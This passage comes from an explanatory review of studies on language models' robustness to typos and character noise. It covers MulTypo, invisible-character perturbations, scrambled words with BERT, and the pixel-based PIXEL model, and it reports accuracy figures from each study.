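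MulTypo swaps two characters only if a touch typist would press their keys with different hands. It can turn "doctor" into "doctro", because the right hand types "o" and the left hand types "r", but it never swaps the "c" and "t", because the left hand types both. It can also swap a letter with the space after a word, as in German "de rTeile" for "der Teile". It leaves digits and common number words intact so that typos don't change the quantities in mathematics problems.

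These rules imitate slips of the finger but not words spelled by ear or missing apostrophes. Swaps are also much more common in MulTypo than in posted questions, where Ravichander and colleagues found that they made up 9 percent of errors. Zhao and colleagues based their proportions partly on Baba and Suzuki's keystroke logs, which contain only errors that the typists corrected.

To check whether the typos looked human, Zhao and colleagues showed 30 misspelled sentences to at least 15 people per language. Half the sentences had MulTypo errors, and half had naive errors, which were made with the same four operations but without regard to keyboard layout. On average, English readers judged 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the 15 naive ones. MulTypo did significantly better in 11 of the 12 languages and slightly worse in Arabic. The readers saw no real typos for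 comparison, so the test doesn't show whether MulTypo's errors match the ones people make.

### Eighteen open models

Zhao and colleagues tested three sizes each of Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, before and after instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. The five tasks were natural language inference, reading comprehension, knowledge questions, school mathematics and translation. With one typo for every ten words, the instruction-tuned models lost these shares of their average scores:

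| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Larger models were more robust to typos in the Gemma and OLMo families, but the largest Qwen model lost the same share of its performance as the smallest. All of these models are small compared with the leading systems of late 2026, which may lose much less.

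The loss depended heavily on the task. One typo per ten words hardly changed the Qwen models' inference scores, but four typos per ten words lowered the instruction-tuned Gemma models' mathematics scores from about 48 to 33 percent. Misreading one word in a mathematics problem can make the answer wrong, while a model can often answer an inference question from the words it still recognises. Zhao and colleagues also limited each worked solution to 200 tokens, so a model that used some of them to work out misspelled words may have reached the limit before finishing.

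Instruction tuning raised scores without making the models more robust to typos. Adding three examples to the prompt also raised the Gemma and Qwen models' scores, but the gap between clean and misspelled questions stayed nearly the same. The examples contained typos at the same rate as the test questions and came with correct answers, much like a tiny set of noise-training data.

### Are familiar typos easier?

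If pretraining has taught models to handle human misspellings, realistic errors should do less harm than unrealistic ones. Zhao and colleagues compared three sources of error on the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B, in English, German, French and Hindi. With four errors per ten words, the scores were:

| Errors | Inference | Reading | Knowledge | Mathematics | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive random edits | 48.83 | 63.20 | 33.20 | 26.00 | 30.16 |
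| WikiTypo | 50.20 | 63.62 | 33.90 | 36.20 | 28.12 |
| MulTypo | 49.30 | 64.90 | 37.52 | 42.70 | 31.39 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models withstand realistic errors better, probably because similar errors occur in their training text. MulTypo seems milder than naive edits, as it did the least damage in 12 of 15 comparisons across the five tasks and three error rates. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, naive edits hurt reading comprehension and mathematics significantly more than MulTypo did at every error rate, but the difference for inference was never significant.

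The Wikipedia errors fit this explanation less well. They come from human edits, yet they did less damage than naive edits in only 8 of the 15 comparisons. One reason may be that some WikiTypo entries replace a word with another that means something else, and familiarity can't help a model much when the sentence has lost its original meaning.

Another possible reason MulTypo lowers scores less is that it leaves numbers unchanged. The largest difference is in mathematics, where seven errors per ten words left Gemma-3-4B with a score of 38.80 under MulTypo, 16.40 under WikiTypo and 12.00 under naive edits. Zhao and colleagues say that the naive program ignores keyboard layout, but they don't say whether it changes numbers. If it does, some of the damage comes from changed quantities. The comparison would be fairer if both programs edited the same words at the same positions.

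The evidence across languages is also mixed. With one typo per ten words, the Gemma models' average score didn't fall in English, the language with the most web text, but fell by 11.9 percent in Russian. The Qwen models' average score, however, fell by 5.6 percent in English and 4.7 percent in Russian.

Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, also attribute their results to familiarity. They misspelled the instruction to translate but not the text to be translated. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, EuroLLM-9B and TowerInstruct-7B. For each kind of error, they measured the correlation between translation quality and the damaged instruction's similarity to the original. Averaged over the six models, it was 0.77 for uniformly random substitutions and 0.49 for a mixture of typical human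 misspellings and typos.

A correlation measures how consistently quality falls as damage increases, not how far it falls. The random errors also covered a wider range of severity, which by itself tends to raise a correlation. People do misspell words by ear, as in "tranzlate", and the correlation for those errors was 0.75, almost as high as for random substitutions.

Many of the lower scores came from models not following the instruction properly. They added comments or repeated the prompt, but the translation itself was often still sound. Some models translated correctly after an instruction that no human could read. Schmidtová and colleagues had left the names of the two languages intact, which was apparently enough to indicate the task.

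Researchers could test familiarity more directly with a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo 2. They could count how often each misspelling occurs in that text and check whether the model handles frequent misspellings better than equally damaging rare ones. To test whether protection carries over to unseen errors, they could remove one family of typos from the training text, retrain the model and test it on that family.

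### An invisible character after every letter

Some errors are so artificial that web text probably contains few examples. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) introduces one designed to stop students from pasting exam questions into chatbots. A program adds one, two or three invisible control characters after every letter, space and punctuation mark. A person sees the normal question, but the tokenizer splits "the" into six tokens, three of which are noise.

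They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some of the models were in a "thinking" mode, in which they write out long reasoning before answering. Accuracy in percent was:

| Model | Clean | One added character | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
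| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 71 percent of problems in which three quarters of the characters were noise, which practice with ordinary typos can't easily explain. This is better evidence of generalisation to unfamiliar input than success on common misspellings, although the training text is unknown here too. The ability varies enormously between models, and Llama-3.1-70B was nearly as accurate as the others on clean problems but almost useless on noisy ones. The noise left all the original letters in order, so success doesn't imply that a model could cope equally well with missing or wrong letters.

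Zhuo and colleagues separated the difficulty of reading single letters from that of ignoring noise. When they split clean problems into one token per character, accuracy fell only from 95.6 to 93.0 percent for Qwen3-32B and from 93.6 to 88.3 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, but from 58.9 to 24.0 percent for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Larger models can therefore read a word letter by letter, and most of Llama-3.1-70B's trouble with noisy text must come from the noise itself.

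The tokenizer can still increase the damage typos do. Adding a visible "A" after every character lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy to 3.2 percent, which was below its accuracy with two added A's. The tokenizer had merged many of the added letters with their neighbours. When Zhuo and colleagues made it keep every character separate, accuracy was no longer lower with one added A than with two.

They then considered whether a model ignores the noise by following an explicit rule, copying one character and skipping the next. Without thinking mode, Qwen3-30B wrote out a cleaned version of the problem, correct or not, in 67 percent of its responses to text with one added character. It solved about half of those problems and a third of the rest. Showing each model one example of such rewriting raised overall accuracy from 43.4 to 78.8 percent for Qwen3-30B and from 10.0 to 50.8 percent for Llama-3.1-70B.

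But the models wrote the cleaned text in ordinary word tokens rather than letter by letter. Zhuo and colleagues therefore propose implicit denoising, in which the network's layers gradually focus on the real characters and recover the meaning before the model writes anything. In Qwen3-14B they found attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which tokens to use, that drew more on the real characters. Accuracy also fell as they added irrelevant noisy text before the problem, whereas a simple copying rule should work at any length.

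Implicit denoising remains a hypothesis. Even a correct rule can be hard to apply to a long text without mistakes, and an attention head that favours real characters may barely affect the answer. Switching off those heads and measuring any drop in accuracy would be a stronger test.

### Scrambled words and their context

Scrambled words are less novel to a language model. Its pretraining data may well include a popular internet text, itself written in scrambled words, which claims that people can read words with jumbled middles. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) ask how much information such scrambling destroys.

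Sorting the inner letters of each word alphabetically turns both "form" and "from" into "form". In the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts with about 1.09 million distinct words, this made only 1,372 words identical to another word. Sorting all the letters, including the first and last, raised the number to 13,904, still only 1.27 percent of the vocabulary.

When scrambling makes different words identical, context usually shows which one was meant. Sperduti and Moreo hid such words in 2.55 million sentences and used BERT to choose between the possible originals. It chose correctly 96.58 percent of the time. It did worse on pairs that fit similar sentences, picking the right word for only 39 percent of the occurrences of "spectre", which has the same inner letters as "sceptre". But the rest of each sentence was spelled correctly, so BERT had more help from context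 than a reader of fully scrambled text would have.

Another experiment trained small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia and tested them on a set of language tasks. After 500,000 training steps, the average score was 0.712 for the model trained on normal text and 0.675 for the one trained on text in which each word kept its first and last letters but had the letters between them sorted. With four times as many steps, the second model reached 0.709. A model trained on words with all their letters sorted stayed at 0.694 however long it trained, which suggests that the first and last letters carry information that context can't fully replace.

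This explains why text with sorted letters remains intelligible, but not how a language model reads random scrambles. Sorting always turns a given word into the same string, which the small models could learn as if it were an ordinary word, while random scrambling can turn it into many different strings. Sorting also keeps most words clearly distinct, which may be why it did less harm than Belinkov and Bisk's letter averaging.

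Sperduti and Moreo did not test large models, but they cite two studies that did. In a 2023 study by Cao and colleagues, GPT-4 was highly resilient to scrambled text. A 2025 study found that a scrambled word's shape matters more to large language models than its context, which suggests that these models make considerable use of the letters.

### Reading text as an image

If broken tokens are the main obstacle, a model without tokens, such as PIXEL, should handle typos much better. PIXEL's input is an image of the text, cut into small patches, and the model is pretrained to reconstruct hidden patches. A typo changes only a patch or two.

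In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues compared PIXEL with BERT, a good match because both had learned from broadly similar English text. They fine-tuned both on 24,000 clean examples per task and then added MulTypo errors. With four typos per ten words, the results were:

| Task | Model | Change in input length | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT | +29.8% | 20.4% |
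| Film reviews | PIXEL | about −1% | 3.5% |
| Inference | BERT | +29.1% | 23.7% |
| Inference | PIXEL | about −1% | 7.2% |

PIXEL's smaller losses support the view that tokenization causes much of the damage in small models. Incidental exposure to typos probably doesn't explain the difference, because the models were trained on similar text. But they also differ in architecture and in what they learned to predict, so the comparison doesn't isolate tokenization. PIXEL still lost 7 percent of its accuracy on the inference task, and GPT-3.5's translation results show that a large model can withstand typos even with subword tokens.

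PIXEL is less accurate on clean text, so it had less accuracy to lose. In a separate experiment on film reviews, BERT scored 92.3 percent and PIXEL 85.9. If the losses in the table applied to those scores, BERT would fall to about 73 percent and PIXEL to about 83. PIXEL would therefore be the better choice only for text with many typos.

PIXEL is also harder to train than BERT. Tang and colleagues trained each model ten times at each of six learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the weights. BERT learned the inference task in all 60 runs. PIXEL learned it in eight or nine of its ten runs at each intermediate rate and in none at the lowest and highest. PIXEL was also slower in a test with a larger training budget, where it typically reached its best score after 21 passes through the data, while BERT needed three.
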